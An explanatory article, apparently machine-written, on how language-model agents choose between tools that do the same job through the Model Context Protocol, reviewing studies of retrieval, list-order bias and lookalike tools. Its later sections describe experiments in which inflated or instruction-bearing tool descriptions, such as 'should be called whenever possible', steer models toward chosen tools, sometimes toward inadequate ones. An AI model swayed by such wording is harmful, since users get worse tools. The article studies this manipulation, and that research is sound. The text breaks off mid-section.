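# How Language-Model Agents Choose Between Tools That Do the Same Job

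## How an agent chooses a tool

A language-model agent is a program that lets a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, take actions as well as write. On its own, a language model only produces text. To look up tomorrow's weather, query a database or send an email, it needs tools, which are outside functions or services that the model calls by writing a short structured request. The program carries out the request and passes the result back to the model.

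In ordinary software, the programmer decides in advance which function does each job and names it in the code. With an agent, the language model makes that choice by default, deciding which tools to call and when, as Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*. They examined 1,723 applications on GitHub and found that only 37.2% require a person to approve a tool call before it runs. In the others, the model can use any tool that the developer or user has switched on.

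The choice is fairly easy when the tools have clearly different purposes, like a calculator and a weather service. It is harder when several tools do the same job. Suppose three weather services each take a city and a date and return a forecast. They are functionally equivalent, meaning that they accept the same kind of request and return the same kind of answer. They can still differ a good deal in operational quality, which is their speed, failure rate and correctness. The model has to choose among them mostly from a few lines of text.

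### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents now find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that saves developers from writing separate connecting code for every pairing of application and service. An MCP server is a program that offers tools in the standard format. The AI application that contains the model, called the host, connects to each server through a small component called a client. Anthropic, which makes Claude, released the protocol as open source in November 2024. A year later the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026, *Two Years of MCP Builders*). Developers downloaded the protocol's software kits more than 700 million times in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million a month a year earlier.

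The largest count of what MCP servers offer is in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026). They gathered listings from 17 online marketplaces, merged the duplicates into 124,267 distinct servers, and extracted 1,328,233 tools from the servers' source code. Other counts are lower, mainly because they are narrower in scope. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) found 78,302 candidate server projects in June 2026. *MCP Registry Census* (Sinha, 2026) found 25,423 servers in the official MCP registry on 28 August. Sinha notes that the registry returns one record per published version, so counting records instead of servers gives 84,241.

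A registry listing does not reliably show that a server runs, let alone that it works well. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from those in the official registry that users install on their own machines, and tried to start each one once, without supplying passwords or making repairs. Only 48.8% completed the opening exchange of messages, while 13.3% needed credentials and 37.5% failed to start. Remote servers did no better in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026), where 76 of 179 listed addresses accepted a connection.

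### One request, step by step

Take a user who types "What will the weather be in Paris tomorrow?"

The developer or user makes part of the choice before the model receives a question, because a host can reach only the servers they have connected. Most of the applications in the study by Majeed and colleagues keep that list of servers in a configuration file. If the file lists only one weather service, the model has no choice of provider. It has to choose when the file lists several, or when the agent can search a large shared catalogue.

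The host asks each connected server for its tools, and each server replies with a list of entries. If there are only a few tools, the host can put all the entries into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it responds. This quickly becomes impractical as tools are added. Engineers at Anthropic counted 58 tools from a typical handful of workplace servers and found that their entries took up about 55,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) before the conversation started. Claude also gets worse at picking the right tool once 30 to 50 are available, according to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, a page of developer documentation, and GitHub's *Tool search* gives a similar warning about "several dozen".

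Larger systems therefore add a retriever, a program that narrows the catalogue to a short list. *BIASBUSTERS* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the retriever picks the tools most relevant to the request, for instance those whose text is closest to it in meaning. Anthropic's version searches the names and descriptions of tools and their arguments, then loads the three to five tools that the request needs. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes a similar way to load rarely used tools only on demand. For the Paris question, the retriever drops the calculators and email tools and keeps a few weather tools. But it works from the same text that the model will read later, so it can drop a weather service with an oddly worded description before the model sees it, however good the service's forecasts are.

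The entries that remain then go into the prompt. The example entry below, for a forecast tool, is modeled on the sample in *Tools* (2026), part of the current Model Context Protocol specification.

```json
{
  "name": "get_forecast",
  "description": "Get the weather forecast for a city on a given day",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": { "type": "string", "description": "Name of the city" },
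      "date": { "type": "string", "description": "Day, as YYYY-MM-DD" }
    },
    "required": ["city", "date"]
  }
}
```

The name identifies the tool. The tool's provider, the company or service that answers the call, writes the tool description as free text. The last part lists the arguments, which are the details the model has to fill in. The specification also allows a display title, icons, a schema for the output, and optional annotations that cover things like whether the tool can destroy data.

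The format has no field for measured speed, failure rate or accuracy, or for who, if anyone, checked the text. Even the annotations are weak evidence. The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted, and Afsar found that 58.8% of 2,766 tools on working servers had none. A provider can write "fast and highly accurate" in the description, but the format gives the model no way to tell whether that claim is based on measurement.

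*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared MCP with OpenAI's format and two popular developer frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and found that all four show the model the same three components of a tool: its name, description and arguments.

The model then chooses a tool by generating more text. It writes the name of one tool and fills in the arguments, in this case something like `get_forecast` with the city "Paris" and the date "2026-12-06". It has to work out the date, using today's date if the prompt contains it. The protocol does not supply a step for checking each service's recent performance, but a developer can add one.

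The host sends the call to the server, the provider answers, and the model receives the answer as text with a flag that marks errors. The flag covers errors such as a failed connection to the underlying service or a date in the wrong format. A correctly formatted forecast that is ten degrees off still comes back with the flag set to "false", and the model uses it to tell the user what to wear.

### Two decisions in one step

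When the model writes `get_forecast`, it makes two choices. It chooses a kind of tool (a weather service rather than a calculator or a web search) and a provider (this weather service rather than the two others on the list). These choices are easy to mistake for one because the model makes both in the same few tokens.

Descriptions are well suited to choosing the kind of tool because they state what each tool does. A wrong choice is also usually easy to notice, since an agent that needs a forecast won't get one from a calculator. Even so, engineers at Anthropic list choosing the wrong tool and passing the wrong arguments as the most common failures, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. Clearer names and descriptions can help in such cases because the tools have different purposes, which the text can explain.

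Choosing a provider is different because every candidate fits. Blankenstein and colleagues gave models groups of five interchangeable services and looked for what best predicted the choice. The strongest predictor was how close the tool's text was in meaning to the user's request, although nothing they tested fully explained the choices. Closeness in meaning is useful for separating weather services from calculators, but it is nearly irrelevant between two weather services, since a description that happens to share the user's phrasing doesn't improve the forecast. Blankenstein and colleagues use the term "selection bias" for a model's steady preference for some tools over others for reasons unrelated to their usefulness.

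The prompt may not identify which provider offers a tool. Tool names need to be unique only within one server, so two servers can each offer a tool called `search`. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that hosts distinguish such tools, for example by putting a server identifier in front of the name. Sometimes that prefix will be the only part of the prompt that identifies the provider.

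An agent that searches the open catalogue will face this second decision constantly, though one with five connected servers may never face it. Tang and colleagues looked at the whole market and sorted the tools they could classify into 58,915 narrow capabilities. They found that 98.5% of these tools shared a capability with at least one other, and 74.1% with at least twenty others. For example, eighteen tools from different servers send an email through Gmail, under names such as `send_gmail_message` and `gmail_send`. The sorting is imperfect, and in a sample check, 85% of pairs within a group were comparable.

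Alternatives with similar names also differ in how recently they have been maintained. In 60.4% of the groups that Tang and colleagues could compare, some projects had seen recent work and others had not. Recent maintenance is only a rough proxy for how a tool performs, but anyone choosing carefully would want to know about it, and the standard entry has no place for it.

### The argument against choosing by description

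Put together, these facts suggest an argument with four premises:

1. The model chooses mainly on the text in its prompt.
2. Between equivalent tools, that text carries little reliable information about quality.
3. Other features of the text and the prompt, such as wording and list order, then decide.
4. Agents do not dependably correct the choice from the results they get.

If all four hold, choice by description does not track quality. The better weather service may still get the call, but only by luck.

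The first premise does little more than describe the interface. Faghih and colleagues go further and write that models rely "entirely" on tool descriptions. "Mainly" seems safer, because a model may recognise a well-known provider from its training data, and a user can ask for a particular service by name.

The second premise is the most open to objection, because a description can signal quality without stating it. A company that runs a dependable service may also write a clear description, so a model that prefers clear descriptions could end up choosing dependable services without seeing any performance figures. The missing fields therefore do not prove the premise. Testing it requires comparing the descriptions with how the tools perform.

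Faghih and colleagues demonstrated the third premise by offering OpenAI's GPT-4.1 two functionally identical tools with the same description and arguments. The model correctly used the first tool on the list in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. The specification recommends that a server list its tools in the same order every time to help with caching. If a host also joins its servers' lists in a fixed order, the same tool would get this advantage every time. Because neither tool was better, the result shows that position can break a tie, but not that it would outweigh a visible difference in quality. GPT-4.1 is also several generations old, and newer models may behave differently.

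The fourth premise matters because an agent could in principle learn from experience everything the text leaves out. An agent that gets an error from one weather service can try the next. A plausible but wrong forecast doesn't prompt it to switch, and neither does a slow answer, unless the host measures the time and reports it to the model. Even if the agent notices a bad answer, the next conversation starts from the same entries unless the host stores what the agent learned.

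## What overlap is and why it makes selection harder

Tools can overlap in their wording, in what they do, or in both. The difference matters because a clearer description can fix some of the resulting problems but not others.

### Three kinds of overlap

Lookalike tools have similar names or descriptions but do different things, so only one of them is right for a given request. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) gives the example of `calculate_sum` and `compute_average`. For the numbers 3, 7 and 2, `calculate_sum` returns 12 and `compute_average` returns 4, so a user who asks for the total needs `calculate_sum`.

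Partly overlapping tools share some uses but not others, so a request may have one right tool or several. A weather service and a web search can both find tomorrow's weather in Paris, but only the web search can find a restaurant there. Microsoft's blog post *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes a more awkward case. Microsoft's agent system Magentic-One can already work with GitHub, where programmers store and share code, through a web browser or by typing commands in a terminal. If a developer adds GitHub's MCP server, the system has a third way to do many of the same jobs. The best one can depend on what the system has already done, because switching to another branch (a separate version of the code) in the browser doesn't switch the branch in the terminal.

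Functionally equivalent tools, such as the three weather services, all fit the request. One may still be the best choice, but none is the only right answer, as `calculate_sum` is.

The same two tools can be lookalikes for one request and overlap for another. *Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) uses `get_current_weather` and `get_weather_forecast` to provoke errors. Only the forecast tool can answer a question about tomorrow, but either tool might be enough when a user who is about to go out asks, "Do I need an umbrella?"

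### How small margins let irrelevant cues decide

A retriever usually compares texts by turning each one into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. It then scores each tool by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the tool's vector and the request's vector point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. Suppose it gives these scores for the question about tomorrow's weather in Paris (the numbers are invented):

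| Tool | Similarity to the request |
| --- | --- |
| Weather service A | 0.71 |
| Weather service B | 0.70 |
| Weather service C | 0.66 |
| Calculator | 0.12 |
| Email | 0.08 |

The weather services score more than 0.5 higher than the calculator, and no small change in wording will close that gap. Services A and B are only 0.01 apart. If B's provider adds the word "tomorrow" to its description and gains 0.02, B moves into first place. The same gain would take the calculator from 0.12 to 0.14, still far below the weather services.

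More generally, let *s* be how well a tool's text matches the request, and let *b* be the combined effect of everything else that influences the choice but has nothing to do with usefulness, such as list position or a familiar name. If the agent picks the tool with the highest total, B beats A whenever

*b*(B) − *b*(A) > *s*(A) − *s*(B).

For tools with distant purposes, the right-hand side is large and *b* hardly matters. For equivalent tools, it is close to zero, so *b* can determine the choice. In Faghih and colleagues' test with two identical descriptions, it was exactly zero, and list position usually determined which tool was chosen. Real catalogues contain many other such cues. For example, one weather tool may call its argument `location` while another calls it `input`. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) varies this naming to isolate its effect.

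When tools look alike, the wrong one can even score higher than the right one. *Outcome-Aware Tool Selection for Semantic Routers* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked for the transcript of a strategy call with executives. A common matching model scored a tool for congressional stock-trading data at 0.337 and the correct meeting-transcript tool at 0.276.

Researchers have looked inside language models for something similar to adding *s* and *b*, though models don't actually do that sum. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) represents each tool as a vector inside the model and measures the gap between the two tools closest to the request. In the three models with enough errors to analyse, a randomly chosen wrong call had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen correct one 74% to 79% of the time. This evidence is weaker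 than it seems, because each model made only 10 to 19 errors, nearly all on lists where at least two tools had example requests of their own. Within those lists, the figure fell to between 51% and 63%, where 50% is chance. The gap may mostly reflect whether the list offered a real choice.

Chen studied 198 wrong choices by three small open models on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calls. Attention is the weight a model gives to each part of its prompt as it writes. In 80% of the errors, the model gave the correct tool's entry the most attention but still named another tool. Moving the correct tool to the top of the list fixed 18.2% of the errors but broke 5.1% of the choices that had been correct, so accuracy stayed at 78%. Artificially increasing the attention on the correct tool fixed 90.9% of the errors, but this requires already knowing which tool is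 correct.

So a wrong choice doesn't necessarily mean that the model overlooked the right tool in a long list. Chen's result also suggests that position matters much less when the text favours one tool than when the descriptions are identical, as the inequality predicts. The two experiments used different models, though, so the comparison is loose.

### What happens to accuracy

Models choose very well among clearly different options. In January 2026, Li asked GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to pick the right "skill" (a short description of a job the model can perform) from a list. When the list had 20 distinct skills, both models chose correctly every time.

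Li then added lookalikes for each skill. One lookalike per skill cut accuracy by 7% to 30%, and two cut it by 17% to 63%. Longer lists can't explain this, because accuracy still fell by 18% to 30% when Li kept the list at 20 entries but filled it with pairs of lookalikes. With ten skills and two lookalikes for each, the larger model, GPT-4o, scored 70% and GPT-4o-mini scored 37%. Li advises describing what is unique about each skill, for example by replacing "process data" with "compute rolling 7-day average". This is sensible for lookalikes, but two equivalent weather services may differ only in quality.

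Retrievers show a similar pattern on real MCP tools. In *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models*, Mudunuri, Wan and colleagues (2026) matched 140 requests against 121 tools from five servers. The top match was suitable for 92% of database requests and 84% of file requests, where tools such as `read_file`, `write_file` and `copy_file` have similar descriptions. It was suitable for only 65% of time and weather requests. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper also reports higher values for the top match's precision, which should be the same number by the paper's own definitions. On both measures, the file server and the time and weather server have the two lowest scores.

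Huang, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of how language models choose between similar tools in *MetaTool Benchmark for Large Language Models*. They collected the names and descriptions of 390 ChatGPT plugins, which were add-ons from outside companies. For each request in the "similar choices" test, they listed the correct tool alongside the tools whose descriptions were closest to it. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) gives Sudoku and Tic-Tac-Toe as an example of two such similar tools. ChatGPT chose correctly 69.1% of the time. The best score was 73.5%, from the small open model Vicuna-7b, and the worst was 44.1%, from Llama 2 13B. Five worked examples in the prompt raised ChatGPT's score to 72.9% but lowered Vicuna's to 63.7%.

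These scores are out of date, but the error analysis is still useful. About 47% of ChatGPT's wrong choices were among the five tools most similar to the correct one, which Huang and colleagues interpret as a sign that wrong choices tend to resemble the right one. But if each list had about ten tools, as Chen and colleagues describe, random errors would fall among those five more than half the time. Only the single most similar tool was chosen more often than chance would predict, accounting for 18.4% of the errors compared with about 11% by chance.

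In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) tested whether shorter lists help. They pooled 370 functions from the Berkeley leaderboard and, for each of 120 requests, ranked them by the words they shared with the request. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 either the top five functions or an adaptive list, with a small trained program deciding how far down the ranking to go. The adaptive lists averaged 2.2 tools.

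| | Adaptive list | Fixed five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct tool was on the list | 76.9% | 84.2% |
| Sonnet chose it when it was there | 93.1% | 87.1% |
| Correct overall | 71.7% | 73.3% |

The gap in the middle row was widest on the 23 requests of medium difficulty, where the correct tool ranked second to fifth. When the correct tool was on the list, Sonnet chose it 76.8% of the time from the adaptive lists and 60.9% of the time from the fixed lists of five.

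The adaptive lists left out the correct tool more often, which slightly outweighed the better choices, so the bottom row doesn't support showing agents fewer tools. On medium requests they included the correct tool only 62.3% of the time, which works out at about 48% correct overall, against 60.9% for the fixed five. Comparing choice rates also somewhat favors shorter lists. They leave fewer wrong tools to pick (a list of one tool gives a perfect choice rate), and the requests on which the adaptive list kept the correct tool may have been easier. Still, when a list of five included a correct tool, Sonnet missed it about one time in eight, so extra candidates do seem to cause errors.

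Some tools are relevant to a task but not needed yet. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) tests agents on 102 calendar, email and file tasks, using a catalogue of 100 tools with simulated results. To move a dentist appointment, for example, an agent must first call `search_events` to find the appointment's identifier and then call `update_event`, but the catalogue also contains `create_event` and `delete_event`, which sound just as relevant. Four models from Amazon and Anthropic completed an average of 83% of the tasks when they were given all 100 tools. The average fell to 61% when they were given only the five tools that shared the most words with the task, a filter that kept plausible tools and sometimes dropped necessary ones.

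Babu and Iyer's own method raised completion to 99% by working out the next necessary step and showing the model only the tool for that step. This removes the choice rather than improving how the model chooses. The method depends on someone having recorded what inputs each tool requires and what it produces. When several equivalent tools could perform the step, it also requires another rule to pick one, and in their main experiment Babu and Iyer use a fixed rule unrelated to quality.

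With all 100 tools on show, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48% of the tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite completed all of them. Together with the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, this suggests that better models are less easily confused by lookalikes. The newest model in these tests, Sonnet 4.6, is no longer current, so today's best models may well do better still. There is less reason to expect the same improvement with equivalent tools, because careful reading can help a model distinguish an average from a sum but can't reveal a difference in quality that the text doesn't mention.

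In 2025, Microsoft researchers studied how often overlap could arise between MCP servers. They launched servers from two public catalogues and kept 1,470 after removing duplicates and those that failed or were empty. They found 775 tools that shared a name with a tool on another server. The most common shared name was `search`, on 32 servers, followed by `get_user` and `execute_query` on 11 each. Some software for building agents stops with an error when two tools have the same name. Many other names were similar, such as `brave_web_search`, `tavily_web_search` and `duckduckgo_web_search`.

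Tools that share a name can overlap in different ways. Two `search` tools may both search the web, or one may search the web and the other a company's files, which makes them lookalikes. The shared name also matters only to an agent that connects to both servers. Microsoft counted names, so its survey gives a sense of how often agents could run into the problem, but not of how often they choose the wrong tool.

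### When a test accepts only one answer

Most of the accuracy figures above come from tests that accept one tool per request. This works for tools that only look alike, but when tools do the same job, it can count good choices as errors. If a test includes four equivalent weather services and accepts only one, an agent that picks among the four at random scores 25%, even though every user gets a forecast.

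Several of these experiments are open to the objection. The catalogue in Repantis and colleagues contains `calc_area_triangle`, `calculate_triangle_area` and `calculate_area`, because the researchers pooled functions written for separate leaderboard tasks. Each request still has only one accepted function, so if Sonnet calls `calculate_triangle_area` when the answer key lists `calc_area_triangle`, it can return the correct area and still be marked wrong. A list of five is more likely than a list of two to contain such a duplicate, so part of the apparent benefit of shorter lists may come from the scoring. Someone would have to check the errors by hand to find out how much.

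Babu and Iyer acknowledge that their count of wrong calls may penalise other valid ways of doing a task. Their results give some reason to think it does, because Nova 2 Lite completed every task with the full catalogue while averaging 1.10 "wrong" calls per task. Those calls may still have wasted time.

The objection may also apply to Li's result on list length. As the list grew from 20 skills to 200, accuracy fell from above 90% to about 20%. Li drew the 200 skills from 40 categories, with five versions in each, so a model that always found the right category and then guessed among the five versions would score 20%. The match may be a coincidence, since Li wrote each request to fit only one skill. But accuracy would fall in much the same way whether the model lost its ability to choose as the list grew or the added skills were near-duplicates.

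In 2023, Huang and colleagues dealt with this problem before testing by merging tools with similar functions into one and splitting up the requests for tools with several functions, so that each request had one correct label. This makes the 69.1% easier to interpret as a score on lookalikes. It also removes equivalent tools from the test, so the score doesn't measure how ChatGPT would have chosen among them.

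### When several answers are right

The alternative is to accept every suitable tool, as Mudunuri and colleagues do. This creates the opposite problem, because an agent can more easily find a suitable tool when there are more of them.

Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, consider an agent with 58 tools, four of which suit the task. Suppose a retriever picks ten of the 58 at random. The chance that it leaves out the first suitable tool is 48/58. The chance that it also leaves out the second is then 47/57, and the last two follow in the same way:

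48/58 × 47/57 × 46/56 × 45/55 ≈ 0.46.

So ten tools picked at random include at least one suitable tool about 54% of the time. If only one tool were suitable, they would include it 17% of the time. A retriever that succeeds 60% of the time would therefore be far better than chance if only one tool were suitable, but it is barely better than chance here.

To correct for this, they divide the observed success rate by the rate that random selection would achieve, and take the logarithm to base 2:

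score = log₂(observed success ÷ random success).

They call the result Bits-over-Random. A score of zero means no better than chance, and each extra point, or bit, means a doubling of the success rate relative to chance. The same idea trained the program that shortened the lists for Sonnet 4.6, by giving it more credit for finding the correct tool in a short list than in a long one. For the 58-tool example, the formula gives these values:

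| Tools on the list | Random success, one suitable tool | Random success, four suitable tools | Highest possible score with four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 9% | 31% | 1.7 bits |
| 10 | 17% | 54% | 0.9 bits |
| 20 | 34% | 83% | 0.3 bits |
| 58 | 100% | 100% | 0 bits |

A good result can still be good after the correction. Mudunuri and colleagues' retriever put at least one suitable tool in its top three for 97.1% of requests. Their figures imply that each request had roughly three suitable tools. If so, three tools picked at random from the 121 would include a suitable one only about 7% of the time.

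The score measures how much the retriever contributes by shortening the list. It falls to zero in the bottom row because the retriever removes nothing, and a list of all 58 tools always contains a suitable one, whatever the model does with it. Repantis and colleagues go further and suggest that this fall explains why agents with many tools choose badly, but that doesn't follow. A model that reads all 58 entries may still choose perfectly, and four suitable tools give it more ways to be right than one.

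The correction for chance also doesn't help with choosing among the four tools. If calling any of them counts as a success, an agent that always calls the slowest and least accurate one gets full marks with or without the correction. If only one counts, the answer key has to name the best tool, and finding it requires sending the same requests to all four and comparing the results, because the descriptions alone don't show which is best.

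## How a reworded description changes which tool is used

Faghih and colleagues (2025) tested how much wording matters by offering models the same tool twice and changing only one copy's description. They took requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, each of which came with one suitable tool, and added a second tool that did the same thing and took the same arguments. They then edited one of the two descriptions, for example by adding a claim that the tool was actively maintained.

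Both copies do the job equally well, so a model that used one far more often than the other would have to be responding to the text or to the order of the list.

### Why each test ran in both orders

Faghih and colleagues scored each copy by its correct usage rate, the share of tests in which the model calls that copy at least once with the right arguments and never with wrong ones. For example, if the request is for tomorrow's weather in Paris and the model calls only tool A with the right city and date, the test counts for A. If it calls only A but with the wrong date, the test counts for neither copy. If it calls both copies correctly, the test counts for both. The two rates therefore don't have to add up to 100%.

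GPT-4.1 chose the first of two identical tools 80.2% of the time and the second 13.6%. If the edited copy had always come first, it would have been chosen almost six times as often as the original even if the edit did nothing. Faghih and colleagues therefore ran every test twice, once with the edited copy first and once with it second. When the two runs are averaged, an edit with no effect gives both copies the same rate, (80.2 + 13.6) ÷ 2 = 46.9%, and so a ratio of 1 to 1.

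### What each edit did

The most effective single edit added to the tool's description that it was "the most effective function for this purpose" and "should be called whenever possible". GPT-4.1 chose the edited copy more than seven times as often as the unedited one.

Adding a claim of active maintenance gave the edited copy 81% of the correct uses from GPT-4.1 (a ratio of 4.28 to 1), but only 64% (1.76 to 1) from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba.

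Faghih and colleagues also tried mentioning famous companies such as OpenAI and Google, adding user counts, adding a usage example, changing the length, and switching between a professional and a casual tone. Mentioning the companies reliably made GPT-4.1 and Qwen choose the edited copy more often, but no other single edit had as large an effect as the claim of effectiveness.

An edit that combined several of these changes led in correct uses by 12.19 to 1 in one model and 11.22 to 1 in the other. These ratios make the combination look much stronger than it is, because a tool already gets 87.5% of the correct uses at 7 to 1 and gets about 92% at 12 to 1.

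The tools' function stayed the same throughout, so the text alone changed which one the models chose. A person choosing between two weather services might also prefer the one described as actively maintained, which would be sensible if the claim were true, but nothing in the experiment supported it. The claim of effectiveness also includes an instruction, "should be called whenever possible". Models are trained to follow instructions, so GPT-4.1 may have been following this one as much as relying on the claim.

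### Praise on its own

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested praise separately from instructions and facts. The main tests used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Each test presented two tools in both orders.

Wang first reused two edits from Faghih and colleagues. Adding a claim that the tool is effective raised its share of uses from about half to about 99% with nano and 88% with mini. The combined edit raised it to about 99% with nano and 93% with mini. So the original result also holds for at least these two newer models.

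Wang next tested praise with no instruction or checkable claim and, for comparison, a checkable specification. The table shows how many percentage points the tool gained from each addition, with examples from the weather listings.

| Added text | Example | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superlative | "A world-class weather forecast tool" | +31 | +39 |
| Popularity | "A popular weather forecast tool among agent developers" | +18 | +16 |
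| Endorsement | "Vouched for by well-known software architects" | +7 | +24 |
| Promised result | "Leave your users delighted" | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | | +44 | +43 |
| Checkable specification | "Forecast grid resolution 9 km" | +28 | +40 |

Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance, and the figures for mini cover only three of the eleven applications tested with nano. On applications that Wang set aside for a final test, using all four kinds of praise together still produced gains of 35 points with nano and 31 with mini. No single kind of praise had a clear effect on those applications, but the tests were too small to detect effects below about 16 points.

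The most worrying result in the table is that calling the weather service "world-class" worked about as well as specifying its grid resolution, which is the kind of fact an agent should use to choose a service.

### How models differ

*Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the original experiment, covers 17 models. They include open and proprietary models of various sizes, as well as reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Here, the most effective edit of each type and the combined edit competed directly with one another. The combined edit and the claim of effectiveness did best overall, while claims of active maintenance worked especially well on proprietary models.

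Larger models and reasoning models were also susceptible to praise, and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini responded strongly. It did so again in exploratory tests by Wang, which paired a neutral description with sales copy for the same tool. DeepSeek-V3 chose the tool with the sales copy in 95% of trials, o4-mini in about 92%, GPT-5.4-mini in 82%, GPT-5.4-nano in 81% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 68%. The sales copy was also longer and used words such as "fastest", so these figures don't isolate the effect of praise as the main tests do.

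Claude chose the tool with the sales copy 68% of the time, which probably understates how much the wording affected it. It picked the second tool on the list in 74% of these trials, whichever description that tool had. Each description came second half the time, so this preference pulls the result towards 50%. In the two applications where Claude had almost no preference for position, it chose the sales copy 89% of the time, although Wang singled out those two only after seeing the data. However, Claude barely responded when Wang added one kind of praise at a time.

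Adding plain, useful information to a tool's description can also make models choose it more often. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* compares brief descriptions with ones that also explain the arguments or the results, using five models available in August and September 2026. With three tools on the list, the fuller description clearly helped in 21 of 30 comparisons and had no clear effect in the other nine.

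The names of the arguments usually mattered more. When an email tool's `to` became `recipient_id`, the renamed tool's share of calls fell to between 1% and 10%, depending on the model. Renaming the argument `receiver` instead left the share between 35% and 51%. The models probably avoided `recipient_id` because it sounds like an internal code, while the user had supplied an email address. Giving both tools the same explanation of that argument removed the drop, so a short note can restore the calls a provider loses to a confusing name.

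With only two tools, a tool's position often affected the choice more than a better description did. For tools that place an order, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first one listed in every trial that varied the description, though it favoured the second position in Wang's tests. A model's position preference evidently depends on the details of the test, which is a good reason to run every test with the tools in both orders.

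Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, tested a description written to a quality standard of accuracy, clear function, completeness and concision. Among five functionally equivalent servers, the model chose the one with this description 72% of the time, compared with 20% under an even split. The other four averaged 7% each, so the model chose the well-described server about ten times as often as a typical rival. Faghih and colleagues got an advantage of roughly the same size from their combined edit, though the two set-ups are too different for a close comparison. Providers who write accurate, careful descriptions may therefore not need to boast about their tools.

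### Whether users get a worse tool

In the experiment by Faghih and colleagues, both copies of the tool did the same thing, so no user would have received a worse answer when the model switched between them. The results show that wording can redirect calls, but this would harm users only if models also chose the better-worded tool when it worked less well.

Faghih and colleagues' experiment shows that wording can lead a model to choose a worse tool, provided the text doesn't reveal the difference in quality. Suppose the edited copy had taken ten seconds longer to answer, or had returned yesterday's forecast. The prompt would have been identical, so the model would have had no reason to choose differently the first time. How often this happens depends on whether worse tools tend to have more persuasive descriptions, and the experiment provides no evidence about that.

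Wang tested cases where the text showed that the praised tool didn't suit the request. In one, a user asked for the weather in Nairobi, and the praised tool covered only the United States. Neither model ever chose a tool with the wrong region or language, however much praise its description contained.

By contrast, both models chose a tool whose numerical limit was too low for the task more often with all four kinds of praise than with none. Nano's rate rose from 16% to 51% of trials across four applications, and mini's rose from 0% to 21% across the two of those on which it was tested.

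| Task | Limit of the praised tool | Limit of the other tool | Nano chose the praised tool: before praise → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handle a 300 MB file | 5 MB | 2 GB | 50% → 80% |
| Find 15 sources | 5 results | 20 results | 8% → 68% |
| Book a meeting for 40 people | 5 attendees | 100 attendees | 5% → 35% |
| Email 120 subscribers | 3 recipients | 500 recipients | 0% → 20% |

An email tool that can reach only three people at a time is clearly worse for sending a newsletter. The file task was hard for nano even without praise, perhaps because the model had to compare megabytes with gigabytes. But nano usually chose correctly in the search task until Wang added praise, so praise can also cause errors in comparisons that the model usually gets right. Mini's errors all came from the search task, where it chose the inadequate tool in 43% of trials with praise.

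Nano and mini are small models, and some stronger ones are much less affected. In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave eight models a set of working tools mixed with flawed lookalikes. The six types of lookalike included tools with outdated data, tools that needed a password the agent didn't have, and tools with inflated descriptions that used phrases such as "research-grade". When asked to convert 5 miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 called `advanced_convert_units` instead of the ordinary `convert_units`.

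Inflated descriptions were the most effective type of lookalike against the six models that companies run on their own servers. On average, those models called a tool with an inflated description in 21.6% of the tasks that included one, compared with 9.4% for the next most effective type. Counting all six types, lookalikes made up an average of 1.0% of Claude Opus 4.8's calls per task, 3.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, 17.8% of GPT-5.2's and 31.1% of GPT-4.1's. Better models seem less susceptible overall, but GPT-5.2 did worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model that averaged 4.1%.

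Adding the lookalikes also lowered GPT-5.2's task completion rate by 11 percentage points but had no detectable effect on the two Claude models. This is some evidence of harm, though the result covers every type of trap. Because the tools returned simulated data, "completed" means only that the agent carried out the task, and a completed task could still contain a wrong fact.

### Why providers have a reason to praise their tools

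Faghih and colleagues write that these edits give developers "a powerful way to promote their tools", and a provider can deliberately optimise a description to attract more calls. Wang uses a simple model to explain why a provider might exaggerate even without wanting to.

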